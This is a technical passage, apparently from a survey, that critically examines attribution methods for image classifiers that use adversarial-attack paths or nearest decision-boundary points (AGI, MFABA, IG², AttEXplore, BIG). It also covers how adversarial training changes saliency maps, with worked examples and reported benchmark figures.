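Pan and colleagues also give a geometric reason for following the attack's curve. A straight line is the shortest path between two images in pixel space, but they consider distance in the network's last hidden layer more relevant, because the network separates the classes there. A detour in that layer might pick up information that distinguishes the input from unrelated examples. The logits are linear in this layer, so their gradient there is constant and steepest ascent follows a straight line. They conclude that backpropagating this gradient to the pixels must produce the corresponding curve in pixel space.

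The conclusion doesn't follow. Let h be the activations of the last hidden layer, let w be the weights that turn them into one logit, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the input. The logit's gradient with respect to the input is Jᵀw. A small input step ηJᵀw therefore changes the hidden layer by about

ηJJᵀw

which is parallel to w only if multiplying by JJᵀ happens to stretch w without turning it. For the path to be straight in any direction at all, JJᵀw would have to keep its direction while J changes from one input to the next.

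A made-up layer with two units, h = (x_1, x_2²), and a logit equal to h_1 + h_2 shows how large the difference can be. Steepest ascent inside the layer raises both units at the same rate, while steepest ascent on the inputs moves the layer in the direction (1, 4h_2). Starting from h = (0, 1), the input attack follows the curve h_2 = exp(4h_1). The second unit at first rises four times as fast as the first. By the time h_1 reaches 0.5, h_2 is about 7.4 and is rising about 30 times as fast as h_1.

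AGI departs from the argument in two more ways. It performs gradient ascent on a probability, whose gradient in the hidden layer changes direction as the probabilities change, and it uses only the signs of the input gradient. As Pan and colleagues remark, steepest ascent can be run even where the last layer is not linear, but the shortest-path argument is then no reason to prefer it.

Their experiment on this point is better than the theory. They kept AGI's adversarial examples but replaced the curved path with a straight line in pixel space, and the high scores in the heatmaps became more scattered. Both paths had the same end points, so the choice of path must have caused the difference. But they judged a few heatmaps by eye and did not measure the path's shape in the hidden layer. The curve may help for a different reason, for instance because steepest ascent tends to give all the products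 the same sign, so fewer cancel.

### MFABA: climbing until the label changes

MFABA uses an untargeted attack. At each step, it moves the input along the gradient that increases the loss, and it stops as soon as the network predicts any class other than the original. It then scores each step using the average of the gradients at the step's two endpoints.

Zhu and colleagues defend the attack path using a property they call aggressiveness. A point is aggressive if it lies within the attacker's budget and has a higher loss than the original input. A straight line between the input and an adversarial example can pass through points that are not aggressive, and they argue that the gradients at those points distort the scores. An attack that takes small enough uphill steps avoids such points. When they deleted these points from a straight-line version of MFABA, the heatmap looked cleaner. However,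 deleting part of a path breaks completeness, and a cleaner heatmap is weak evidence that the deleted gradients were wrong.

Anyone who reimplements MFABA first has to decide whether it attributes the loss or the probability of the original class, because the paper's formula and pseudocode differ. The formula multiplies loss gradients by the attack's movements. The pseudocode puts a minus sign in front of the same sum and takes the last gradient from the model's output instead of the loss. The minus sign is correct for the probability of the original class, which falls during the attack, but it would reverse the signs in a map of the loss. The pseudocode also leaves out the learning rate when it updates the image.

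### IG²: moving towards a reference example

IG² needs a second input, the reference, which is a real example from another class. The attack looks for a change δ that makes the two inputs look alike to the network's last hidden layer:

minimise ‖h(x + δ) − h(x_ref)‖²

At each iteration, the method computes the gradient of this distance, divides it by its length, and moves the image a step of fixed size in the opposite direction. It stores every image along the way. It then adds up the gradients of the original class's output along the stored path, each multiplied by the step taken there. Zhuo and Ge repeat this for about 10 references and average the scores.

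The attack path does not end at the reference. A toy function from the paper, y = max(x_1, x_2 − 1), shows this, with the output serving as the hidden layer. The input is (3, 3) and the reference is (0, 0). At first only x_1 affects the output, so the attack lowers x_1 until it reaches (2, 3). It then lowers both features together and ends at (0, 1), where the output is zero. IG along the straight line from the reference gives x_1 a score of 3 and x_2 a score of 0. If the attack alternates evenly between the two features after (2, 3), x_1 gets 2 and x_2 gets 1.

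Zhuo and Ge claim that the end point is realistic because it matches a real example, unlike the result of an ordinary attack. This does not follow, because matching the output does not determine the input. Their own toy function, for example, produces the same output for (0, 1) and (0, 0). Similarly, a picture of a Doberman whose activations match those of a gorilla need not look like a gorilla. They also avoid calling the end point an adversarial example, because they don't restrict the change to a small neighbourhood of the input.

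They report that small steps give clean maps that miss parts of the object, while large steps cover the object but add noise. The number of steps matters little once the distance has levelled off. One likely reason is that normalised steps never shrink, so the image then moves back and forth around the minimum and the forward and backward products largely cancel.

### AttEXplore: borrowing attacks that fool several models

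A transferable attack produces adversarial examples on one model that also fool others. Zhu and colleagues observe that training data usually lie far from the decision boundary, so a network's boundary can be inaccurate. They want the path to cross the boundary at a point that would still be on it if the network were slightly different. Because they are explaining the network as it is, they keep its parameters fixed and vary the input instead.

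They justify this substitution with a linear model with weights (1, 2) and input (3, 4). Its output is 11, and setting either the first weight or the first input value to zero lowers it to 8. This works for a single linear layer, but a weight in the tenth layer of a deep network has no corresponding pixel.

At each step, AttEXplore makes 20 copies of the current image and adds random noise to each. It uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite every copy as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then multiplies the strength of each pattern by a random factor and converts the copies back into images. AttEXplore averages the gradient of the loss over these copies and moves the image by a fixed amount along the sign of that average. Finally, it adds the movement times the average gradient to the attribution scores.

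The published settings don't match the formulas exactly. They list a standard deviation of 16, but a random factor that varied that much would destroy the image. The intended standard deviation is probably 0.5, which is listed separately as "mask control". The settings also include a momentum of 1.0, which doesn't appear in the formulas.

Without momentum, each sign step increases a feature's score by the step size times the absolute value of the average gradient. A full run sums these increases over ten steps, and a one-step run is a saliency map smoothed over noisy copies. The paper's tests suggest that the remaining steps add little. They use the insertion score, which tracks the network's confidence as pixels are revealed in order of importance. On Inception-v3, the score was 0.424 after one step, 0.464 after ten and 0.466 after thirty. Replacing the altered copies with the plain gradients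 of PGD lowered it to 0.402, so the copies seem to contribute more than the length of the path.

AttEXplore takes its gradients from altered copies, so its scores are not guaranteed to add up to the change in loss along the path. The paper's proof that they do uses the ordinary gradient at each point of the path, which AttEXplore does not compute.

A more basic objection is that such a map partly explains models other than the one the user asked about. If one network relies on a quirk that similar networks lack, a transferable attack will tend to avoid the quirk and the map will leave it out, even though someone checking that network for faults would want to see it.

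### AttEXplore++ and related methods

*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps this scheme but uses gradients from other attacks. Some of these attacks carry over part of the previous steps' gradients as momentum. Others randomly resize or shift the image, or sample gradients at nearby points. AttEXplore++ is the name for whichever attack works best on a given network. The paper's text assigns the MIG attack to Inception-v3 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and the GRA attack to ResNet-50, VGG16 and the transformer MaxViT-T.

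On four of the five networks, the scores reported for AttEXplore++ are identical to those of one attack in the comparison used to choose the best attack. The attacks were therefore chosen and tested on the same images, which makes the reported average gain of 7.57% over AttEXplore larger than it would be on new images. For VGG16, the reported scores are those of MIG, although the text names GRA.

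MIG computes integrated gradients (IG) at every step and uses them to steer the attack. IG requires a baseline, so every step depends on a choice of baseline, which attack paths were supposed to make unnecessary.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to transferability, but their results on MaxViT-T don't fit this explanation well. On that model, plain PGD reached an insertion score of 0.540, higher than every transferable attack in the comparison except GRA. Sampling gradients near the image, as GRA does, may help for reasons unrelated to fooling other models.

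They also describe two related methods. Iterative Search Attribution adds scaling parameters so that features gain importance gradually as the search proceeds, and Local Attribution searches the space around the input to avoid ineffective intermediate points. Charachon and colleagues applied a path method to medical images, and Rahnama and Tseng built an explainer that ranks features by how an adversarial attack behaves.

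### With or without a target class

The MFABA and AttEXplore papers both object to AGI's use of target classes. A targeted attack may pass through several other classes before it reaches the chosen one, and AGI keeps adding to its scores throughout. The objection is strongest when the targets are drawn at random from 999 wrong classes, most of which have little to do with the picture. Recording the predicted class at every step shows whether the objection applies. If the prediction leaves the original class at step 4 and reaches the target only at step 15, the last eleven steps move the image from one wrong class to another.

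The extra steps add little to AGI's scores, because AGI attributes the probability of the original class, and once that probability is close to zero, so is its gradient. The steps still take time, and they could dominate the map if the score function were a logit.

Pan and colleagues argue for targets using a photograph of a koala in a tree. When the attack aims at "toilet tissue", only the animal gets high scores, but when it aims at "polecat", part of the trunk does as well. They suggest this is because koalas live in trees and polecats don't. This is a single picture, and they did not check the explanation, for example by removing the trunk and measuring whether the network's output for "polecat" rises relative to "koala". But the example shows that a target lets the user ask why the network chose one class over another. With an untargeted attack, the user can ask this only about the class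 the attack happens to reach.

Zhuo and Ge have broader evidence that the comparison class matters. In photographs with another object beside the subject, such as a saxophone with its player, references from classes that the network ranked highly kept the scores off the other object. On plain backgrounds, scores from unrelated references covered the subject more completely. Zhuo and Ge also explained a small text classifier that sorts questions by answer type. For a question about the name of a Protestant revolt, nearly every reference from another class gave "revolt" a high score, while references from the same class gave it a score with the opposite sign.

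AGI therefore replaces the choice of a baseline image with a random choice of classes. Pan and colleagues argue that 20 classes are enough because many comparisons rely on the same features. For example, the features that distinguish a Labrador from a cat are much like those that distinguish a shepherd dog from a cat. In their tests, the maps changed little beyond about ten classes. A user can easily check the map for a particular image by running AGI again with newly drawn classes. If the user wants to compare the prediction with a specific alternative, such as a harmless mole instead of a melanoma, one attack targeting that class is more direct than 20 attacks targeting random classes.

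### Logit, probability or loss

The score function determines how much each part of the path contributes to the attribution. With two classes, the probability of the original class depends only on the gap between its logit and the other class's: p = 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). Suppose an attack reduces the gap from 8 to 0 in eight equal steps. The last two steps produce 25% of the fall in the gap but 76% of the fall in probability. A map of the probability therefore mostly shows which features mattered near the boundary, after the attack had already altered the image. The early steps contribute little, even though they are closest to the image the user asked about.

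A logit gives the early steps full weight, but the original class's logit can rise during a successful attack, as the three-class example in the MFABA paper shows. For a targeted attack, the original class's logit minus the target's avoids both problems, because it does not flatten out when the network is confident and it must fall to zero before the target can overtake the original class.

The loss, by contrast, gives more weight to the end of the path. Its gradient lies along the same line as the probability's, so an attack that normalises its steps follows the same path with either function. The scores still differ because the loss gradient is divided by p, which shrinks along the path and so gives later steps increasing weight. If an attack lowers p from 0.99 to 0.01, half of the fall in probability comes after p passes 0.5, compared with 85% of the rise in the loss.

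When the attack and the attribution use different functions, the functions are easy to confuse. In the AttEXplore paper, Zhu and colleagues restate AGI with the adversarial class's gradient in both the step and the score. Taken literally, their version makes every feature's score zero or negative, and it attributes the rise of the adversarial class instead of the fall of the original one. If every score in a map has the same unexpected sign, the functions may have been mixed up.

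### Step rule and limits on the change

AGI's theory divides the gradient by its length, while its pseudocode uses the gradient's sign. Pan and colleagues switched to the sign because sign steps cross the decision boundary more easily. The division remains in the pseudocode but has no effect, since it doesn't change any signs.

Sign steps move weak background pixels as far as influential ones. Normalised steps avoid this, but they produce a much shorter path at the same learning rate. For a photograph with 150,528 values, a sign step of 0.01 has a Euclidean length of 3.9, 388 times that of a normalised step of 0.01. MFABA offers both kinds of step and lists a single learning rate. If that rate applies to both, 50 normalised steps cover a distance of at most 0.5, and the attack is more likely to run out of steps before the label changes.

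The pseudocode for AGI, MFABA and IG² does not keep the image within a perturbation budget or the valid brightness range. The path can therefore include pixels darker than black, and the network's gradients at such inputs are weak evidence of how it treats photographs. Checking the smallest and largest pixel values on the path is enough to detect this.

Clipping the image solves that problem but can introduce an error in the scores. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.98 and the attack step would raise it by 0.05. Clipping to 1 means the pixel moves by only 0.02. Code that multiplies the gradient by the intended step, as AGI's pseudocode does, would then make this product 2.5 times too large. Computing the movement after clipping fixes the error. If the scores add up to the change in output with clipping off but not with it on, this error is the likely cause.

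### When to stop

If an attack reaches its step limit without changing the label, the baseline is still in the original class. The attack's scores then explain a drop in the model's confidence rather than a change in its prediction. AGI's pseudocode returns these scores without a warning and adds them to the scores from successful attacks. The attribution map should be reported with the predicted class at the end of each path.

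AttEXplore has the opposite problem, because it takes a fixed number of steps whether or not the label has already changed. Zhu and colleagues defend the extra steps in AttEXplore++ by arguing that they make the adversarial example more likely to fool other models. The extra steps are hard to justify when the goal is to explain one model's decision. The score function is the loss, so steps after the label change can easily supply most of the total, and their contribution reflects how a wrong answer becomes more wrong. Plotting the running total against the step number, with a mark where the label changes, shows how much of the map comes from these later steps.

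Stopping at the first label change, as MFABA does, avoids these extra steps only if each step is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an AGI step of 0.05 is about seven times as large as the single FGSM step that changed GoogLeNet's prediction. With steps of that size, an untargeted attack could succeed on its first step and land far beyond the decision boundary, leaving a path with only two points. If repeating the attack with half the step size noticeably changes the map for a given image, the steps are still too long.

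## Measuring from the nearest decision boundary

An attack that overshoots the decision boundary gives its attribution a distant baseline, and a roundabout route adds the gradients of every input along it. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, proposed two attributions that use the adversarial example but not the attack's route. Both start from the adversarial example x′ closest to the input x in Euclidean distance. The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient of the original class's logit at x′. Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) is ordinary IG with x′ as the baseline, so it adds up gradients along the straight line from x′ to x.

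### Boundary normals in a ReLU network

A two-class linear classifier that predicts from the sign of w·x + b has a flat decision boundary. The vector w is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary, and moving along it is the shortest way across. The gradient equals w at every input, so a saliency map computed anywhere gives the normal.

Each logit of a ReLU network is linear until a ReLU switches on or off, so the decision boundary, where two logits are equal, is flat inside each linear region and bends where regions meet. The gradient at the input describes only the input's own region. If the nearest piece of boundary lies in a different region, the saliency map is normal to an imaginary boundary that would exist only if the input's region extended further. Wang and colleagues point out that iterative attacks usually beat FGSM, which uses only the gradient at the input, and they take this as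 a sign that the mismatch is common.

BSM does not always give the normal either. Two classes meet where their logits are equal, so the normal is the difference between the two logits' gradients, while BSM uses the gradient of one logit. Suppose z_A = x_1 + 3x_2 and z_B = 3x_2. The network predicts A whenever x_1 is positive, so the normal is (1, 0). BSM gives (1, 3), with the higher score on x_2, which has no effect on the decision. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, use the difference in their formula for the distance to the boundary:

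distance = min over j ≠ c of (z_c − z_j) / ‖∇z_c − ∇z_j‖

Here c is the predicted class. The formula is exact if the network is linear from the input to the boundary, which the paper says is rarely true in practice. Explaining the gap z_c − z_j instead of z_c alone would remove the fault from both BSM and BIG.

Even a correct normal describes only one piece of the boundary, and many others may lie nearby. BIG accounts for more of them because its line usually crosses several regions. The gradient is constant within each region, so BIG averages the regions' gradients, weighted by how much of the line each region contains, and multiplies the result by x − x′. If x′ is the closest adversarial example, every point nearer to x has the original class, so the whole line is in that class except at x′.

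### Searching for the closest point

Finding the closest boundary point exactly would also show whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance. That problem is NP-hard for piecewise-linear networks, according to earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite, so no known method solves every case in a practical time. Each region is easy to check, but the number of on-off patterns can double with every added ReLU.

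Wang and colleagues therefore run several attacks and keep the closest adversarial example. They run PGD with a series of Euclidean budgets, from 36/255 to 1.1 on the standard ImageNet network. They also run APGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest Euclidean change that works. The networks are all ResNet50s, and the budgets in the first column are those used in adversarial training.

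| Network | Average distance, PGD alone | Average distance, all attacks | Adversarial example found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 0.549 | 0.548 | 72.1% |
| ImageNet, L2 budget 3.0 | 2.870 | 2.617 | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ budget 4/255 | 2.385 | 2.058 | 98.9% |
| ImageNet, L∞ budget 8/255 | 2.378 | 1.949 | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.412 | 0.120 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | 1.288 | 1.096 | 99.9% |

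The Carlini–Wagner attack produced the whole improvement, and adding APGD changed none of the averages. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, PGD alone ended more than three times as far from the input as the combined search. These distances are only upper limits, since a closer adversarial example may exist.

When every attack fails, the search returns the last point of the PGD run, which still has the original class. The "boundary" attribution then measures from a point that is not on a boundary, as with AGI's failed attacks. This happened for more than a quarter of the images on the standard ImageNet network. A successful attack may also stop some way past the boundary. Bisecting the line from the image to the attack's endpoint fixes this, and ten halvings locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length.

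BIG is slow mainly because it has to search for x′. In timings by Zhu and colleagues on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, BIG processed 0.37 images per second, IG 6.8 and MFABA 51.6. If the integration inside BIG takes as long as ordinary IG, the search takes about 95% of BIG's time.

### The closest point in the product example

For f = x_1·x_2 and the input (2, 1), the closest boundary point is (2, 0), at a distance of 1. An attack that follows the Euclidean gradient in tiny steps ends at (1.73, 0) instead, at a distance of about 1.04. The gradient at the input is (1, 2), so the attack first lowers both features, then turns more directly towards the x_1-axis as x_2 falls.

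BSM at (2, 0) is (0, 2), which is normal to the boundary there. BIG's line changes only x_2, so x_2 receives the full score of 2 and x_1 receives 0. These scores correctly identify the smallest change that reverses the decision, but they are misleading about what f depends on, because setting either feature to zero would make f zero.

BIG's scores can also change abruptly between similar inputs. For the input (1.1, 1), the nearest boundary is the axis where x_2 = 0, and x_2 gets the whole score of 1.1. For (1, 1.1), the other axis is nearer and x_1 gets the whole score. The gradient-following attack gives x_1 0.39 and x_2 0.71 for the first input and the reverse for the second, and its scores change gradually in between. IG from a zero baseline gives each feature 0.55 for both inputs. Two almost identical photographs could therefore get very different BIG maps if two pieces of the boundary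 are about equally close, even if the search always finds the nearest point.

### Straight line or attack route

Wang and colleagues object that a PGD route is usually extremely non-linear and complex, and that PGD need not end near the input. The distances in the table support the second point. But a better attack could find a closer end point, and an attribution could follow that attack's route instead of a straight line. They give no measurement of how much the routes bend to support the first point. They found that BIG locates objects better than AGI, but the two methods differ in their end points, the number of wrong classes and the score function as well as in their paths. They also argue that a curved path breaks the symmetry axiom, which is a separate dispute.

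Zhu and colleagues object to the straight line because, they argue, gradients at points with a lower loss than the input add noise. Such points can occur even on the way to the closest adversarial example. Suppose the loss along the line starts at 0.5, falls to 0.2, climbs back to 0.5 and then rises until the label changes. By the path identity, the loss attributions over the dip sum to zero, because the loss is the same at both ends. Deleting exactly the dip therefore preserves completeness, provided the steps are fine enough.

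A dip can still move score from one feature to another, for example by adding 0.3 to one and subtracting 0.3 from another. Whether this counts as noise depends on the question. The gradients in the dip are real and reflect the network's initial rise in confidence in that direction. Someone studying how the network behaves between two inputs should keep them, but someone who only wants to know which changes raised the loss has a reason to leave them out.

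Zhu and colleagues write that a line may contain many such points but don't say how many. They also tested a hybrid that assigns the attack's stored gradients to positions on the straight line, either by distance travelled or by projecting each attack point onto the line. The resulting maps looked like BIG's with less noise. If that impression is right, the source of the gradients matters more than the direction of movement. But the hybrid multiplies gradients from one path by movements along another, so the path identity no longer guarantees the sum of the hybrid's attributions.

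In their numerical tests on three networks, MFABA had better insertion scores and BIG had better deletion scores. The deletion score tracks confidence as the top-ranked pixels disappear, so lower is better. On Inception-v3, MFABA scored 0.541 on insertion against BIG's 0.484, while BIG scored 0.056 on deletion against MFABA's 0.063. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the route either, because the two methods stop at different points and explain different score functions.

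Pan and colleagues' test with a straightened AGI path is still the cleanest evidence on the choice of path. The curved path looked better, but the comparison was only visual. A convincing test would keep the adversarial example and the score function fixed, change only the path, and measure the difference over many images. Until someone runs it, there is good reason to use BIG's close end point, but much less reason to prefer either path over the other.

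### Two bounds on the gap between gradient and normal

Wang and colleagues expect the choice to matter less for adversarially trained networks, where they argue that even the gradient at the input is close to the boundary normal. Their first formal argument assumes that the gradient changes slowly. They call a saliency map g (λ, δ)-robust at x if, for every input x″ within distance δ of x,

‖g(x″) − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x″ − x‖

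Proposition 1 states that if the closest boundary point x′ lies within δ, and n is the normal there, then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

The proof takes n to be the gradient at x′ and replaces x″ with x′ in the definition. The proposition therefore only restates its assumption, and it repeats BSM's mistake of treating one logit's gradient as the normal.

The bound also does not show that robust networks do better. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the input, which makes the bound's right-hand side larger. The average distance was 4.8 times as large for the ImageNet network trained with an L2 budget as for the standard one, so the bound becomes tighter only if λ falls by a larger factor. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that connects robust predictions with stable gradients, but they report no values of λ.

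Theorem 1 applies to a single-layer network, m(x) = ReLU(w·x), under randomised smoothing, which averages the network's behaviour over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the smoothed gradient g has length at least some constant c everywhere within distance ‖x − x′‖ of x, then ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ is approximately bounded by a number proportional to 1/σ.

The proof doesn't establish this rate. It derives an upper bound proportional to the distance ‖x − x′‖, then replaces that distance with the certified radius, within which smoothing guarantees that the label stays the same. The closest adversarial example lies at or beyond that radius, so the replacement can make the bound too small. The proof also contains a scaling error. It replaces the ReLU with a smooth function whose sharpness β it takes to be proportional to 1/σ², but the noise distribution in the proof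 has a width proportional to 1/β, so β should be proportional to 1/σ. With this correction, the 1/σ cancels with the certified radius, which is proportional to σ, and the bound no longer depends on σ.

For this small network, the answer can be calculated directly. The smoothed gradient is

g(x) = w · Φ( w·x / (σ‖w‖) )

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. The gradient points along w at every input, whatever the value of σ, so smoothing cannot improve its direction. Only its length varies, and for two fixed inputs the difference in length is at most proportional to 1/σ. The theorem's conclusion is therefore true for fixed inputs, but it gives no information about alignment.

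In the conference version of the paper, which has the same title, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2022) dropped the rate from the theorem and claimed only that the bound falls as σ grows. For deeper networks they relied on a ResNet50 experiment with 500 images and 50 noisy copies of each. The distance between the smoothed gradients at the input and at the boundary fell as the noise increased. But averaging gradients that point in different directions shortens the average, and shorter vectors are closer together even if their directions don't agree any better.

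### The alignment experiment

The same problem affects the main experiment. Wang and colleagues computed attributions for 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet pictures and 5,000 from CIFAR-10, and measured the Euclidean distance between each ordinary map and its boundary version, using AGI as a second boundary method for IG.

| Maps compared | ImageNet, standard | L2 budget 3.0 | L∞ budget 4/255 | L∞ budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10, standard | L2 budget 0.5 |
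|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map and BSM | 8.48 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 1.61 | 59.96 | 1.23 |
| IG and AGI | 13.52 | 0.36 | 1.19 | 0.86 | 28.20 | 1.43 |
| IG and BIG | 17.07 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 1.45 | 31.22 | 2.73 |

On ImageNet, training with an L2 budget reduced the distance between IG and BIG by a factor of 25 and between IG and AGI by a factor of 38. Wang and colleagues interpret this as better alignment with the boundary normals, but they do not mention rescaling the maps first. Without rescaling, the distance depends on the size of the scores as well as on how much the maps disagree. For example, the maps (10, 0) and (0, 10) pick out different features and are 14.1 apart. Dividing every score by 20 reduces the distance to 0.7, even though the maps disagree as much as before.

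Robust networks tend to have smaller gradients, and the distance formula of Etmann and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much smaller. If the gap between the top two logits were the same in both networks, a boundary 4.8 times as far away would imply gradients 4.8 times smaller. This alone would reduce the distance between IG and BIG from 17.07 to about 3.6. The remaining drop to 0.69 could come from better agreement between IG and BIG, a smaller logit gap in the robust network, or both. The estimate is crude because neither network is linear over these distances and the search failed on about a quarter of the images.

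Another problem with comparing IG and BIG is that their paths differ greatly in length. With a black baseline, IG's path changes a mid-grey pixel value by 0.5. BIG's whole path on the standard network is about 0.55 long, which changes a typical pixel value by roughly 0.0014. Unless the gradients along IG's path are hundreds of times weaker than those along BIG's, the IG map is far larger than the BIG map, and the distance between the two maps is roughly the size of the IG map.

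Gradient size could also explain the differences between the robust networks. The L2-trained network had the smallest distances on ImageNet. For small perturbations, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can raise the loss by about ε times the gradient's Euclidean length, so L2 training directly reduces the same length that the experiment measures. Wang and colleagues suggest a related reason, that the L2 norm is its own dual while L∞ training controls the gradient's L1 norm.

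Within the standard ImageNet network, saliency maps closer to BSM also tended to concentrate more on the labelled object, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.46 on two localisation measures. On two other measures, the correlations were −0.19 and 0.07. Training can't have caused these differences between images, since the network is the same throughout. But gradient size also varies between images, and pictures with one clear object may simply have smaller gradients.

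Wang and colleagues conclude that plain IG on a robust network can replace the boundary methods, giving effectively identical explanations with much less computation. The distances between the maps are not enough to show that the explanations are effectively identical. Dividing each map by its own length before the comparison, or comparing how the maps rank the pixels, would show how much of the fall in distance reflects closer agreement between the maps.

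### Saliency maps that resemble the image

Etmann and colleagues avoid the problem of gradient size, because their measure divides by the gradient's length. Their "alignment" is between an image x and its own saliency map g:

α(x) = |x·g| / ‖g‖

This measure equals the length of the input x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the gradient g, so multiplying g by a nonzero constant doesn't change the measure. It was introduced to explain why objects become recognisable in the saliency maps of robust networks.

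For a linear classifier that predicts from the sign of w·x, α(x) equals the distance from x to the boundary. With w = (3, 4), the inputs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, but the first points along w and lies 5 from the boundary, while the second lies 3 away. If the classifier adds a constant, α(x) and the distance no longer match. With 3x_1 + 4x_2 − 20, for example, the input (3, 4) is only 1 from the boundary, but α(x) is still 5.

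Bias terms play the role of this constant in a ReLU network. Let g† be the gradient of the gap between the predicted class's logit and that of the nearest rival, α† the alignment computed with g†, and β† the part of the gap that comes from the bias terms. Etmann and colleagues prove that the distance given by their formula is at most

α† + |β†| / ‖g†‖

Using the ordinary saliency map instead of g† adds another error term, which grows with the angle between the two gradients. If the error terms are small, alignment is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A small ‖g†‖ also weakens the result, because it is in the denominator of the bias term.

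To test the link, Etmann and colleagues made networks more robust by adding the squared length of the loss gradient to the training loss. They varied the strength of this penalty across 16 networks for handwritten digits and a series of ResNet50s for ImageNet, and attacked 1,000 images per network. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary for all three attacks used to measure that distance. On the digits, the median alignment rose and then levelled off. The link was weaker for individual images than for medians, and stronger in networks that behaved more linearly.

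The penalty acts on the gradient's length, but α doesn't depend on length, so the training must also have changed the gradient's direction. This makes it less likely that the robust networks of Wang and colleagues merely have scaled-down gradients. It doesn't show that their gradients match the boundary normals, because α compares a map with the picture, not with those normals.

Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. Black pixels have the value zero and contribute nothing to x·g, so correctly marking an empty area as important does not raise a map's alignment. Changing the colour scale or subtracting an average also changes the alignment. A map that copied the photograph would have the highest possible alignment, regardless of what the network had used.

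### Sparser attributions after adversarial training

A map can also become easier to read because fewer features have high scores. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, derive this effect for one-layer networks. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the loss be h(−y w·x), where h never decreases. Under the worst L∞ change of size ε, the loss becomes

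h( ε Σ_i |w_i| − y w·x )

One training step then changes weight i in proportion to

h′ · ( y x_i − ε · sign(w_i) )

Ordinary training has only the first term in the brackets. The average of that term, a_i, measures how strongly the feature is associated with the label. The second term pulls every weight towards zero with the same force. With ε = 0.1, and treating h′ as constant, a positive weight keeps growing if a_i is 0.5 but shrinks if a_i is 0.05, while ordinary training would increase it in both cases.

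Their theorem covers the average change over a group of features in one training step, not the fully trained network. It requires h to be convex, the features to be shifted so that their averages in the two classes are opposite, and the group to be independent of the other features given the label. In a one-layer network, zero weights give zero IG scores, so sparse weights produce sparse attributions.

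In experiments, the effect extended to convolutional networks trained on images of digits and clothing, and to DeepSHAP, another attribution method. The attributions became much sparser with little or no loss of accuracy. Chalasani and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index, which depends on how unequal the scores are, not on their overall size, so smaller gradients alone cannot explain the result. An L1 penalty on the weights worked almost as well for logistic regression but clearly less well for the deep networks, so sparse weights are probably not the main cause in deep networks.

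Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for one-layer networks, adding a term for stable IG scores to ordinary training is equivalent to adversarial training. Chen, Wu and colleagues proved that adversarial training is equivalent to training with one form of their attribution penalty, and this holds for deep networks too. But their result concerns attributions of the loss between an input and its attacked version, so it does not guarantee that an IG map of the prediction, computed from a black baseline, will be stable or sparse.

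In all these experiments, the attribution method stays the same and the network changes. A bank that trains a robust copy of its loan model may get a shorter list of reasons from the copy, but those reasons explain the copy's decisions. They apply to customers only if the bank uses the copy to decide on loans, which means accepting any loss of accuracy.

### Training with explanations in 2026

Some recent training methods use attributions to decide which features a network should ignore. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on partly masked copies of an input. The method flags features whose LIME scores are unstable or unsupported by a reference network, and features with large gradients. It masks these features, penalises their gradients and adds FGSM examples to the training data. On CIFAR-10,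 accuracy under a PGD attack with ε = 0.01 rose from 44.06% to 71.41%. FGSM training alone could account for part of this gain, and the paper reports no numerical scores for the attributions.

They also derive a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example, but the formula omits the gradients of the flagged features once those gradients are small, so it overstates the guarantee. Under an L∞ budget, an attacker can change the output as much through 3,000 features with derivatives of 0.01 as through one feature with a derivative of 30.

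Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* that adversarial training alone doesn't make a network rely on meaningful features, since an attribution map can stay stable under attack while highlighting the background. Their method trains on PGD examples and penalises changes in Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap computed from a convolutional layer. It also rewards heatmaps that resemble a greyscale version of the photograph. This reference needs no human labels, but brightness is a poor guide to relevance. For a photograph of a black dog on snow, the greyscale reference would direct the heatmap towards the snow.

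They prove a bound on how much a change of background can alter the prediction, and claim that this bound is smaller for their networks than for networks trained with standard adversarial training. The proof treats the explanation as the gradient with respect to the input, but the training uses Grad-CAM, so the proof does not show that the training reduces the quantities in the bound.

On eight image collections, their networks were far more accurate under attack than the alternatives they tested. On one collection, accuracy was 98.23%, against 77.43% for the runner-up. The explanation scores were mixed. On seven of the eight collections, removing the highlighted regions lowered confidence more than it did for networks with ordinary training, which suggests that those regions mattered more. But keeping only the highlighted regions also preserved less of the original confidence on seven of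 the eight. The main comparison includes no network trained only on PGD examples, so it cannot show whether the explanation terms improved on plain adversarial training.

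## Checking which axioms survive

In attribution research, an axiom is a property that a method should have for every network and input. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would show whether a strange map came from the method, the network or the unnatural test inputs. IG satisfies their axioms when the user fixes the baseline and path beforehand. An attack path depends on the network at every step, so each axiom has to be checked again.

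### Completeness

The path identity implies that completeness holds on any path where the chain rule applies, so attributions along an attack path satisfy it except for the error from taking finite steps. Zhu and colleagues state completeness as an exact equation for MFABA, but their derivation drops the remainder of a Taylor expansion.

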